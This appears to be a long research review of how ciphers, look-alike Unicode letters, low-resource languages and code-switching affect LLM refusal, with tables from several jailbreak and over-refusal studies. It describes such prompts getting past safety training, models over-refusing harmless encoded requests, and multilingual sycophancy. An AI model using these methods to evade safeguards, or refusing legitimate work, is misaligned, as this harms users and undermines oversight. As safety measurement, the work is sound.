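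Even asking a model to decode a harmful text can trigger refusal. In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) asked models from 2024 to decode texts without acting on them. Averaged over four ciphers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 71% of harmless texts and 46% of harmful instructions exactly. For the Caesar cipher, the figures were 99% and 64%. A score that gives credit for partly correct text fell by a similar amount, from 1.00 to 0.65, so Claude seems to have produced nothing resembling the original for about a third of the harmful texts. Since it could read the cipher, it was probably refusing to decode them.

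In Atbash, by contrast, exact matches fell from 90% to 58% while the looser score fell only from 0.98 to 0.89, which suggests small copying errors. Claude's overall drop therefore includes both refusals and mistakes. Maskey and colleagues count refusals to decode as over-refusal, because decoding an instruction doesn't carry it out, and a content moderator may need to know what a message says.

### What newer models can read

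Frontier models now read encoded text well enough that incomprehension offers little protection. In *Base64Bench*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, perfectly decoded 58% of Base64 strings containing about 130 random characters. Random strings are a hard test because a model can't guess characters from context, as it can in an English sentence.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found a similar trend across several Claude models. They put harmless biology questions inside 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length. Much of the difference came from the ability to decode; Claude Opus 4.5 read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Because the questions were harmless, the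 experiment measured how well the models could answer encoded requests, not how often they would refuse harmful ones.

The evidence on refusal is thinner, but simple encodings seem to be weak attacks. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* reports that Base64 had a limited effect on two mid-sized Qwen2.5 models from 2024. On SORRY-Bench, Qwen3.5-27B complied less often with requests in ASCII codes, Morse and both ciphers than with plain ones, though this could be partly because it didn't understand them.

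More elaborate ciphers still cause failures. *Three Minds, One Legend* (2025) suggests that reasoning may help Claude 3.7 Sonnet resist a simple cipher but make it more vulnerable to complex ones. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5. Both papers describe attacks designed to succeed, so they don't show how often these models would fail on an ordinary encoding. Guard models may not help, since *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) found that two of them blocked at most 2 of 100 harmful prompts in each of eight encodings.

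A model may also be able to recover a request's meaning without using it to decide whether to refuse. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) tested this on small models, using mostly transliterated prompts and some leetspeak, by asking each model to decode the prompt before responding. Refusal rose in 11 of 15 combinations of model and rewriting. For requests in ITRANS, a fixed scheme for writing Indian languages in Latin letters, Gemma-3-4B's refusal rate rose from 34% to 86%, compared with 100% in the native script. Refusal rose most where the model decoded accurately, so these failures came from the model not acting on a meaning it could work out.

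### The harm gap

Even after misreadings are separated from refusals, a model can understand a prompt and refuse it because of its format. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* by encoding harmless requests as well. They then calculated each model's harm gap, which is its refusal rate on harmful prompts minus its rate on matched harmless ones. A model with a gap of zero refuses both equally often, so its refusals don't indicate whether a prompt is harmful.

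The researchers used JailbreakBench, a public collection of 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same topics. Without matched topics, a model might seem to recognize harm when it was only reacting to the subject. The researchers replaced Latin letters with Cyrillic ones that look the same, and added a template, a sentence telling the model that the request was encoded. They tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

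| Model | Plain: harmful refused | Plain: harmless refused | Plain: harm gap | Encoded: harmful refused | Encoded: harmless refused | Encoded: harm gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 82 | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 81 | 91% | 30% | 61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 79 | 93% | 48% | 45 |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 37 | 91% | 63% | 28 |

In plain English, Llama refused 92% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. With look-alike letters, it refused 99% of both, while Qwen refused 91% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones. A benchmark with only harmful prompts would rank Llama as slightly safer than Qwen, even though only Qwen's refusals still depended on whether the request was harmful.

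Encoding raised Mistral's refusal rate from 38% to 91% for harmful requests and from 1% to 63% for harmless ones. A test using only harmful requests would be even more misleading here, because it would suggest that encoding made Mistral much safer. Its harm gap shrank by only 9 points, which is within the margin of error, while the other three models' gaps shrank by statistically significant amounts.

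Misreading doesn't explain these results. In a separate test, the four models decoded and restated 88% to 98% of the harmful prompts written with look-alike letters. They decoded the harmless ones about equally well, except for Tülu, which decoded 78% of the harmless prompts and 88% of the harmful ones.

However, the judge model also counted responses as refusals when they merely repeated the prompt or had nothing to do with it. Two other models labelled a sample of responses and put 63% and 49% of the supposed refusals in one of those two groups. Zhang and colleagues therefore recalculated the gaps without responses that repeated the prompt, and Llama's gap barely changed. Some of the remaining "refusals" may be irrelevant answers, so Llama's 99% is best read as the share of requests it failed to help with.

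Zhang and colleagues also reviewed eleven papers on attacks that transform a prompt and found that nine didn't test any transformed harmless requests. These include the CipherChat paper and one by three of the same researchers, which reports that mathematical encodings expose gaps in model safety. An influential 2023 paper used a single harmless prompt. Handa and colleagues went furthest, rewriting all 50 of their harmful requests as harmless ones with much the same vocabulary, but they didn't compare the results with refusals of the same requests in plain English.

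### What the template does

Encoding a prompt alters its letters and adds a template announcing the encoding. Zhang and colleagues separated the effects of these two changes by adding a condition with the template around an unencoded request. If the harm gap falls in this condition, the template must be responsible. Any further fall when the letters are also changed comes from the letters. The table gives harm gaps from a second run, whose plain and encoded figures differ slightly from those above.

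| Model | Plain | Template only | Template and altered letters | Lost to template | Lost to letters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83 | 16 | −1 | 67 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82 | 80 | 55 | 2 | 25 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 80 | 52 | 43 | 28 | 9 |
| Mistral-7B | 36 | 48 | 27 | −12 | 21 |

Most of Llama's decline came from the template, which raised its refusals of harmless requests from 10% to 83% with no letters changed. The same template made almost no difference to Qwen, whose 27-point loss came almost entirely from the altered letters. Comparing only plain and encoded prompts would have made the altered letters appear responsible in both cases.

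The template in this control describes an encoding that isn't there, and a model may respond badly to that contradiction. If so, the template may have a different effect when the text really is encoded. But Qwen handled the same contradictory prompts normally, so the contradiction alone doesn't make a model refuse.

Post-training probably explains some of the differences between models. Tülu and Llama-3.1-8B start from the same base model, yet Tülu kept a gap of 45 points and Llama kept none. Zhang and colleagues also tested Tülu at three stages of post-training. Its harm gap on encoded prompts rose from 20 to 46 points because it refused far fewer harmless requests. Its refusal of encoded harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, a change that was not statistically significant. A benchmark with only harmful prompts would have shown no improvement, or even a slight decline.

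### A different encoding, a different result

Four models and one encoding are a narrow basis for a general claim, so Zhang and colleagues looked for other encodings that the models could read and respond to without constantly repeating the prompt. Of the seven they considered, only one besides look-alike letters met both conditions on more than one model. It uses the bold letters that Unicode, the standard list of computer characters, includes for mathematics.

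| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Harm gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 41% | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86% | 9% | 77 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 44% | 6% | 38 |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | not defined |

Mistral couldn't decode the bold letters, so its apparent refusals are misreadings. The other three models decoded them perfectly. Llama's gap was 18 points instead of zero, and Qwen's was almost as large as in plain English. The loss therefore depends on the combination of model and encoding, and the results for look-alike letters don't show that encoding in general destroys a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues did not establish why the two encodings had different effects.

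Bold letters also made some models stop refusing many harmful requests that they understood. Llama refused 92% of harmful requests in plain English but only 59% in bold letters, and Tülu's refusal rate fell from 95% to 44%. These figures can't be converted into compliance rates, because a response that doesn't refuse may still contain nothing harmful. Zhang and colleagues tried a judge that labelled responses as successful attacks or not, but discarded its results because it flagged 61% to 70% of the responses to plain, harmless requests as successful attacks. Handa and colleagues used the same general type of judge, which is a reason to be cautious about their exact unsafe rates.

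### How far the harm gap results reach

A developer might reasonably refuse all prompts written in Cyrillic look-alikes, since few people have an honest reason to use them. The results don't show that refusing encoded text is a mistake, and Zhang and colleagues take no position on this. They object to a score that can't distinguish a blanket refusal from a judgment about the request. A blanket refusal would also block more honest users for some encodings than for others. Programmers routinely paste Base64 into chatbots, as Maddula points out, and text copied from websites can contain odd characters that the user never sees.

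The figures apply only to four small models from 2024, and the researchers make no claim about frontier models. With 100 prompts per condition, differences of less than about 15 points are unreliable. The researchers also chose their encodings and thresholds using the same prompts that produced the results.

A frontier model could differ from these four in either direction. It can read encodings that are meaningless to a 7-billion-parameter model, including Base64, which none of the four could decode. Understanding the request may let it apply the same judgment as in plain English and keep a large harm gap. But it also gives the model more opportunities to comply with harmful requests, as GPT-4 did in 2023. Measuring its accuracy on encoded questions can't show which happens, because both require it to understand the prompt.

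## Are models less safe in low-resource languages?

When researchers first tested GPT-4 in 2023, it was far less safe in some low-resource languages than in English. Tests of models from 2024 and 2025 mostly show a smaller gap, though it varies by model. Some models comply with harmful requests less often in other languages than in English. As with ciphers, a low compliance rate may only mean that the model didn't understand the request, which explains much of the apparent safety in Yoruba.

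### GPT-4 in 2023

Yong and colleagues translated the 520 AdvBench requests into twelve languages with Google Translate, sent them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and translated the responses back into English. People then labelled each response. The table shows English and eight of the twelve languages.

| Language | Complied | Refused | Unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
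| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Thai | 10.4% | 86.0% | 3.7% |
| Hindi | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| Italian | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |

The study's best-known figure, 79%, counts a success in any of the first four languages, whose average rate was 35%. If a request's success in one language were unrelated to its success in the others, the four rates would combine to

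$$1 - (1 - 0.531)(1 - 0.431)(1 - 0.289)(1 - 0.160) \approx 0.84$$

The observed 79% is close to this, so a request that GPT-4 refused in Zulu still had a good chance of succeeding in one of the other three languages.

Counting a success in any language also raises the figure for high-resource languages. Chinese, Arabic, Italian and Hindi averaged 3.4% individually and reached 11% combined. The gap is large by either method when both groups are counted the same way. The 2026 review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* compares the combined 79% for four low-resource languages with the rates for individual high-resource languages, which makes the gap look even larger.

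The unclear responses also affect the comparison. GPT-4 complied less often in Hmong than in Zulu overall, but when the unclear responses are left out, its compliance rate is higher in Hmong (86%) than in Zulu (76%).

Yong and colleagues counted a response as compliance if it engaged with the request, even if it was not very useful. They noticed that an English jailbreak prompt produced more detailed instructions than translating the request did, perhaps because GPT-4 writes better in English.

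### MultiJail

The same month, Deng and colleagues released MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in English and nine other languages. Fifteen came from OpenAI's GPT-4 report, and the other 300 were opening lines from conversations in which people had tried to get harmful responses from Anthropic's models. Native speakers translated the prompts. Google Translate then put the responses into English, and GPT-4 judged them.

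On average, GPT-3.5 gave unsafe responses 4.3% of the time in the three high-resource languages and 14.9% of the time in the three low-resource ones. For GPT-4, the averages were 3.6% and 10.2%. Deng and colleagues concluded that speakers of low-resource languages were about three times as likely to encounter harmful content.

Each group has only three languages, so one language can change its average a lot. GPT-3.5 gave unsafe responses to 28.3% of prompts in Bengali but 7.9% in Swahili, the same rate as in Vietnamese, a high-resource language. Without Bengali, its low-resource average would be 8.3%, about twice the high-resource average.

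Yong's and Deng's results are closer to each other than their headline figures are. Both studies tested the same version of GPT-4, and they share five languages besides English.

| Language | Yong and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Italian | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| Chinese | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| Arabic | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Thai | 10.4% | 5.1% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 12.7% |

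The two groups used different prompts, translation methods and judges, yet their rates are within two points of each other in every language both tested except Thai. The headline figures differ mainly because Yong and colleagues included Zulu and Scots Gaelic and counted a prompt as a success if it worked in at least one language. When Deng and colleagues counted this way across their nine languages, GPT-4's rate was 27.3%, compared with an average of 6.0% per language.

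To simulate a deliberate attack, Deng and colleagues combined each translated request with an English jailbreak prompt. GPT-4 responded unsafely to 28.3% of requests in English and an average of 40.7% in the other languages. The rates were similar for high-resource (40.2%) and low-resource (44.8%) languages, so the jailbreak prompt seems to have mattered more than the language. When they translated the jailbreak prompt too, GPT-3.5's rate of unsafe responses fell from 80.9% to 58.7%, probably because it was worse at interpreting the translated instructions.

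This attack also succeeded with 79% of requests on GPT-4 in at least one of the nine languages. That figure includes the effect of the jailbreak prompt, while the 79% from Yong and colleagues comes from translation alone.

### Has the gap closed?

*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, from May 2026, tested seven commercial models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. The researchers used Google Translate to put MultiJail prompts into Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu, and labelled the responses by hand. Only DeepSeek had a jailbreak rate above 10% in any language, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Every model had its lowest rate in English, but the differences between languages were not statistically significant (p = 0.089).

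The paper presents this as a large improvement, citing a harmful response rate of 83.49% for Swahili in 2023. But that rate comes from Deng's test with the added jailbreak prompt. With plain Swahili prompts, the same model gave unsafe responses 7.94% of the time, a lower rate than DeepSeek's in the new study.

There is better evidence of progress in Zulu, where GPT-4 complied with 53% of Yong's requests in 2023 and GPT-4o complied with no more than 10% in the 2026 test. But the two studies used different prompts, and the 2026 test included only the 47 prompts whose translations scored best on three automatic measures. With so few prompts, one response changes a rate by about two percentage points, so the test could easily miss a moderate gap.

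The same paper argues that poor translation makes models look safer in low-resource languages than they are. In its tests of longer conversations, attacks in Zulu succeeded 49% of the time with machine-translated scripts and 62% of the time when native speakers corrected the opening message and continued the conversation themselves. But success in English also rose, from 73% to 88%, when people took over from the scripts, so the Zulu increase may owe as much to the speakers' skill at steering a conversation as to better translation.

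Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, found a small safety gap between English and five other languages in Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model from 2024. He sent the model 75 HarmBench requests in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Llama Guard 3, a small guard model, labelled none of the 75 responses to the English requests unsafe, but it labelled 35 of the 375 responses to the translations unsafe (9.3%).

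Of those 35 responses, 24 came from requests that HarmBench classes as contextual, which include a passage of background text and make up a third of the requests. Gaikwad calculates that a difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0013), but his calculation treats the 375 responses as independent, and they come from five translations of the same 75 requests. No native speaker checked the labels, and Gaikwad describes the experiment as only an existence proof.

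### Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

The most careful of the 2026 studies, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026), used native speakers as judges. It tested six models from 2024 and 2025 in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English. The researchers wrote more than half of the 400 requests specifically for Nigeria, on topics such as ethnic insults and false claims about elections. A native-speaking linguist corrected machine translations into Yoruba, and another native speaker translated the requests into Pidgin from scratch.

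Two native speakers of each language labelled the responses and also recorded whether the model had understood the request. The published rates use 120 responses per model and language. Each cell below gives the share of harmful responses, then the share of requests understood.

| Model | English | Yoruba | Nigerian Pidgin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aya 101 | 60% / 68% | 25% / 28% | 48% / 52% |
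| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% / 98% | 6% / 92% | 12% / 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18% / 50% | 41% / 72% | 23% / 55% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16% / 74% | 31% / 31% | 31% / 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34% / 82% | 11% / 8% | 46% / 50% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13% / 99% | 1% / 8% | 28% / 87% |

Anyanwu and colleagues report that harmful responses increased for most models in the Nigerian languages. The rate did rise for four of the six models in Pidgin, but it fell for four in Yoruba. Three of those four probably gave fewer harmful responses because they didn't understand the requests. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B each understood 8% of the Yoruba requests, and Aya 101 understood 28%. The fourth, Gemini, understood 92% and refused 55%.

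GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.3-70B were less safe in Yoruba than in English. GPT-4o mini refused 47% of the requests in English and 1% in Yoruba, while Llama-3.3-70B refused 38% in English and none in Yoruba.

The comprehension scores are also questionable. GPT-4o mini scored 50% for comprehension in English, but it surely understood more than half of the requests. That score is close to the share of requests it didn't refuse (53%), so the annotators may have counted its refusals as failures to understand. They evidently didn't do so for Gemini, which refused 69% of the English requests and still scored 98%.

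Gaikwad found that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses more often in Yoruba (9%) than in English (0%), while Anyanwu and colleagues found the reverse, with 11% in Yoruba and 34% in English. The Yoruba rates are similar, so whether Yoruba appears more or less dangerous than English depends on the English requests and on what counts as harm. Anyanwu's annotators counted even overly positive generalisations about an ethnic group as harmful, and a guard model would probably not flag these.

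Pidgin is a better test than Yoruba of whether safety training carries over, because most of the models understood it much better. The rate of harmful responses rose by 15 percentage points for both Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B and by 12 for Llama-3.1-8B, while Gemini's rate hardly changed. Each rate has a margin of error of up to nine points, so GPT-4o mini's five-point increase could be due to chance.

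### How recent is the evidence?

The August 2026 review concludes that the multilingual safety gap persists. It covers 50 studies, selected from about 1,500 records, and shares several authors with the Yoruba study. It didn't rerun any tests or combine the results into one estimate, and its evidence includes the 2023 findings on GPT-4. Its conclusion is compatible with the May 2026 finding that plain translation is now mostly ineffective, because the review also covers code-switching, more elaborate attacks and open models. It also found that African languages have few safety benchmarks, so the size of the gap is unknown for most of them.

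None of these tests included a frontier model from 2026. Among open models from that year, Qwen3.5-27B had a clear gap in Tamil on SORRY-Bench, but none in French or Chinese. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests, but a model can have a high overall rate and still do poorly in one language. For example, Claude Fable 5.1's 94.67% across seven languages could come from about 95% in every language, or from 99% in six and 69% in the seventh.

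### Mixed languages and changed scripts

A model that refuses a request in English and in Hindi may not refuse it in a mixture of the two. *Code-Switching Red-Teaming* (Yoo, Yang and Lee, 2024) tested this by having GPT-4o merge the ten language versions of each MultiJail prompt into one. The merged prompts contained almost eight languages on average. GPT-4o also judged whether each response was unsafe and whether the model had understood the prompt. The table shows the share of unsafe responses for six of the ten models tested. The last column shows how many of the mixed prompts each model understood.

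| Model | English | Javanese | Mixed | Understood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.4% | 19.0% | 29.5% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7% | 21.0% | 26.0% | 67.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.3% | 8.9% | 3.2% | 80.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.3% | 28.6% | 33.6% | 78.1% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 20.5% | 41.1% | 46.7% | 85.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 18.1% | 37.2% | 43.2% | 70.2% |

Mixed prompts produced 1.9 to 2.5 times as many unsafe responses as English ones. The abstract instead reports 46.7% more successful attacks with code-switching, and Anyanwu and colleagues repeat this figure in rounded form. The 46.7% matches Qwen's rate of unsafe responses to mixed prompts, but not the increase for any of the six models.

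For GPT-4o, Llama, Qwen and Mistral, plain Javanese prompts alone produced more than half of the increase from English to mixed prompts. Mixing added a further 5 to 11 points for every model except Claude 3 Sonnet, which did better on mixed prompts than on Javanese ones. Yoo and colleagues suspect that the developers had trained Claude on the prompts, most of which come from an Anthropic dataset.

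The English baselines look too high. The judge found refusal phrases in 99.2% of GPT-4o's English responses, so nearly all the responses it called unsafe must also have contained a refusal. On the same English prompts, Deng and colleagues found an unsafe rate of 0.6% for an earlier version of GPT-3.5, compared with 15.4% here. Code-switching may therefore have much more than doubled the true unsafe rate, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

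Yoo and colleagues also varied the number of languages in prompts to GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B, and found more unsafe responses as they added languages, particularly low-resource ones. Prompts that mixed only two languages still drew more unsafe responses than prompts in a single language. The two-language result is more relevant to bilingual users, since few people write in eight languages at once.

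Yoo and colleagues also built the mixed prompts from a language model's translations instead of native speakers' translations. This lowered GPT-3.5's rate of unsafe responses from 29.5% to 22.7%, even though the model understood more of the prompts. They think the native speakers used more slang and indirect expressions, which made the requests harder to recognize as harmful. Tests that rely on machine translation could therefore understate the risk from prompts that native speakers write. In Deng's study, however, machine translation led to slightly more unsafe responses than human translation (11.2% against 10.2%).

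Transliteration, such as typing Hindi in Latin letters, needs to be tested separately because, like misspelling, it changes how the tokenizer splits familiar words. Gemma-3-4B's refusals were weaker in ITRANS, a formal transliteration scheme, which shows that the script can matter even when the language stays the same. But people spell less consistently when they transliterate in everyday messages, so the ITRANS results may not apply to those messages.

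### Attackers and speakers

The risk from attackers and the risk to ordinary speakers need different measurements. An attacker can try several languages and needs only one to work, so it is reasonable to count an attack as successful if it works in any of them. A speaker usually writes in one language, so the rate of unsafe responses in that language matters most.

Fixing one language would therefore help its speakers more than it would hinder attackers. Suppose OpenAI had made GPT-4 refuse every harmful request in Zulu in 2023. The compliance rate for Zulu speakers would have fallen from 53% to zero, but by the formula above, an attacker's chance of success across the four languages would have fallen only from 84% to about 66%.

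Attackers also have other methods, which work much better than translation on some models. On SORRY-Bench, misrepresentation in English worked on GPT-4o about three times as often as translation into Tamil. But even if translation is of little use to attackers, a Tamil speaker who asks about self-harm in their own language could be harmed by the answer.

Models can also harm speakers of low-resource languages who ask harmless questions. The August 2026 review reports that gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model from 2025, told users in Hausa that toxic local products were safe for humans. A test that only counts refusals of harmful requests would miss this error, because asking whether a product is safe is not a harmful request.

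*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh et al., 2026) studied a related risk, that models are more likely to agree with false or dangerous opinions in languages they know less well. The researchers tested six open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters in 38 languages. They paired each prompt with two prepared replies, one that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused, and measured which reply the model gave a higher probability.

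All six models favoured agreement more often in five languages that standard instruction training barely includes, such as Khmer and Lao, than in high-resource languages, by 11 to 36 points. The difference was about as large for dangerous topics as for harmless ones (20 and 18 points for Qwen2.5-7B). Gemma 3 12B and Sarvam-M had almost no gap between high-resource languages and a middle group that included Hindi and Tamil, which their developers had made a particular effort to support.

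A model that understood nothing and chose at random would agree half the time, so weaker comprehension could explain some of the increases. It can't fully explain why several models agreed more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics in the five least-supported languages. But the test only measured which of two sentences the models favoured, so it doesn't show what they would write to a Khmer speaker.

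## Why do studies of translated prompts disagree?

Two large studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, May 2026) reported that 22 of 61 model configurations gave unsafe responses more often in English than in any of nine other languages. *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, October 2026) tested ten models in English and 78 low-resource languages. When a model had answered a prompt safely in English, the translated version got an unsafe response 21.9% to 44.4% of the time, depending on the model.

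Both results could be true of the same model, because the first is a comparison of overall rates and the second is a count of only the prompts on which the model does worse after translation. Studies also disagree because they use different models and prompts, and because some translations change what a prompt asks for.

### Bypass rates and overall rates

Migone's bypass rate is the share of prompts answered safely in English that get an unsafe response after translation. Counting only these prompts makes sense because if a model already complies with a request in English, its compliance in Hausa isn't evidence that translation works as an attack.

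But the condition also leaves out every prompt that becomes safer in translation. The table shows an invented example with 100 prompts.

| | Unsafe in Hausa | Safe in Hausa | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe in English | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Unsafe in English | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The bypass rate is 15 out of 60, or 25%, which is within Migone's range. Yet the model's overall rate of unsafe responses is higher in English (40%) than in Hausa (30%).

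Chance alone can also produce a high bypass rate. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may get a refusal once and an answer the next time. Suppose a model responds unsafely to any prompt 25% of the time, whatever the language. Its bypass rate will be 25% in Hausa, and also 25% if the researcher sends the English prompts again. A second English run would therefore give a baseline. Zhang and colleagues collected ten responses to every prompt and found that prompts in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili got a mixture of safe and unsafe responses more often than English ones did, so a single response is least reliable in those languages.

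Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) appears to describe the same project as Migone's and gives ordinary unsafe rates. From English to the low-resource languages, the rate rose by 20 to 25 percentage points for the most affected models and by less than 6 for a group that was unsafe in every language. If the two accounts cover the same responses, at least one model had a bypass rate of 21.9% or more while its unsafe rate rose by less than 6 points.

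Welo Data sells multilingual evaluation, and its choice of prompts is also some reason to expect high absolute rates. The 210,000 responses work out at about 266 prompts per language. These included "controversial" prompts and topics such as medical advice, where people disagree about what counts as unsafe.

### Why the ranking changes

Migone estimated the bypass rate under three conditioning schemes. Nine of the ten models changed rank between schemes, although the responses were the same. This can happen because conditioning on English safety keeps only the prompts that a model answered safely in English, and those prompts differ between models.

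In another invented example, a test has 60 blatantly harmful prompts and 40 borderline ones. Model A answers all 100 safely in English. After translation, it fails on 10% of the blatant prompts and half of the borderline ones, so its bypass rate is 26%. Model B answers all the blatant prompts safely in English but only 10 of the borderline ones. After translation, it fails on 15% of the blatant prompts and 60% of those 10, so its bypass rate is 21%. Model B gets the better score despite being worse on both kinds of prompt, because its bypass rate excludes the 30 borderline prompts it had already failed in English.

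A researcher could instead score both models on the 70 prompts that both answered safely in English. Model B's rate would stay at 21%, but Model A's would fall to about 16%, reversing the ranking. Both methods are reasonable ways to estimate how often translation gets past a refusal, so Migone's range is more useful than any ranking of models based on it.

### A formula for the causes

Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, the family of exam-scoring methods that AIMS applied to SORRY-Bench, to try to separate the influence of the model, the prompt and the language. They sent the 315 MultiJail prompts, in all ten languages, to 16 commercial models. Most were the smaller, cheaper models of their families, such as GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and several versions of Gemini Flash. The researchers tested each model at up to four randomness settings, which gave the 61 configurations.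 They collected ten responses per prompt from each configuration, and GPT-5.2 graded the resulting 1.9 million responses.

In its simplest form, the formula for the probability of a safe response is

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma(\theta_j - \beta_i - \gamma_L - \tau_{iL}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The other symbols have these meanings:

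- $\theta_j$ is the general safety of model $j$.
- $\beta_i$ is the difficulty of prompt $i$, meaning how hard it is for models to respond to it safely in English.
- $\gamma_L$ is the difficulty that language $L$ adds to every prompt.
- $\tau_{iL}$ is the cross-lingual gap, the extra difficulty of prompt $i$ in language $L$ beyond what the other terms predict.

The full version adds two terms:

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

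Here $\delta_{jL}$ is how much safer or less safe model $j$ is in language $L$ than the other terms predict, and $\alpha_i$ is how sharply prompt $i$ separates safer models from less safe ones. English is the reference language, so $\gamma$, $\tau$ and $\delta$ are all zero for English.

In an example with invented numbers, a prompt has a difficulty of 0.5 and an $\alpha$ of 1, and Swahili adds 0.3. Model A has a general safety of 3 and does slightly worse in Swahili ($\delta = -0.2$). Model B has a general safety of 1 and does better in Swahili ($\delta = 0.8$).

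| Probability of a safe response | English | Swahili, no gap ($\tau = 0$) | Swahili, large gap ($\tau = 2$) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 92% | 88% | 50% |
| Model B | 62% | 73% | 27% |

For model A in Swahili with no gap, the sum is (3 − 0.2) − (0.5 + 0.3) = 2, and $\sigma(2)$ is 88%. Model A is less safe in Swahili than in English, while model B is safer. If the prompt has a large gap, both models are less safe in Swahili. Two studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about Swahili just by testing different models or different prompts.

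The responses alone can't separate $\gamma$ from $\tau$. If Swahili's $\gamma$ went up by 1 and every Swahili $\tau$ went down by 1, the predictions would be identical. To separate $\gamma$ from $\tau$, Zhang and colleagues choose as anchors the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages, and assume that the $\tau$ values of these prompts are close to zero. They also assume that most other $\tau$ values are small. But if a translation system softened every prompt in a language, $\gamma$ would absorb the error, which would then look like a property of the language.

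The researchers tested their choice of anchors on simulated data. When half the prompts had a gap and all the gaps pointed the same way, 60% of the chosen anchors were bad, which is worse than picking at random. When the directions were mixed as in their real data, 27% were bad. The estimates can still predict responses. Given one safe and one unsafe response not used to fit the formula, it ranked them correctly 94% of the time, compared with 89% without $\tau$.

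### Models that do worst in English

The 22 configurations that did worst in English consisted of all 16 of Grok's, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's five. Configurations of the same model behave alike, so this is evidence about only a few models. When the researchers kept one configuration per model, 6 of the 16 models did worst in English. If all ten languages were equally safe, we would expect one or two models to do so by chance.

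Grok's versions without reasoning responded unsafely to 35.4% of English prompts and 18.8% of Bengali ones, a large reversal of the pattern in older studies. With reasoning, the rates were 10.0% and 6.8%. GPT models more often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as the older studies would predict.

English was also the least safe language when Zhang and colleagues averaged all the configurations, but this result is much less informative. Grok makes up a quarter of the configurations, and its English rate is about 7 points above its Swahili rate, which alone adds almost 2 points to the difference between the two averages. Because one very unsafe model can raise the average for a whole language, *Lumen-bench* (2026), a multilingual test of models that operate software tools, compares each model with itself across languages. Even so, its evidence for a gap was not consistent across languages and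 prompts.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar count on a second dataset, XSafety, where 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English. But the 22 now included eight GPT configurations, and eight fewer Grok configurations than on the first dataset. Whether a given model does worst in English evidently depends on the prompts, so the replication is less close than the similar totals make it look.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compared 14 models' scores on English prompts with their scores on a full set in four languages, including English. Two DeepSeek models scored slightly better on the full set, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 to 0.53, where 1 is perfectly safe. Including the English prompts hides part of the drop, and Gemini must have scored about 0.49 on the other three languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both sets, so the benchmark can't show whether either model is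 less safe in one of the languages.

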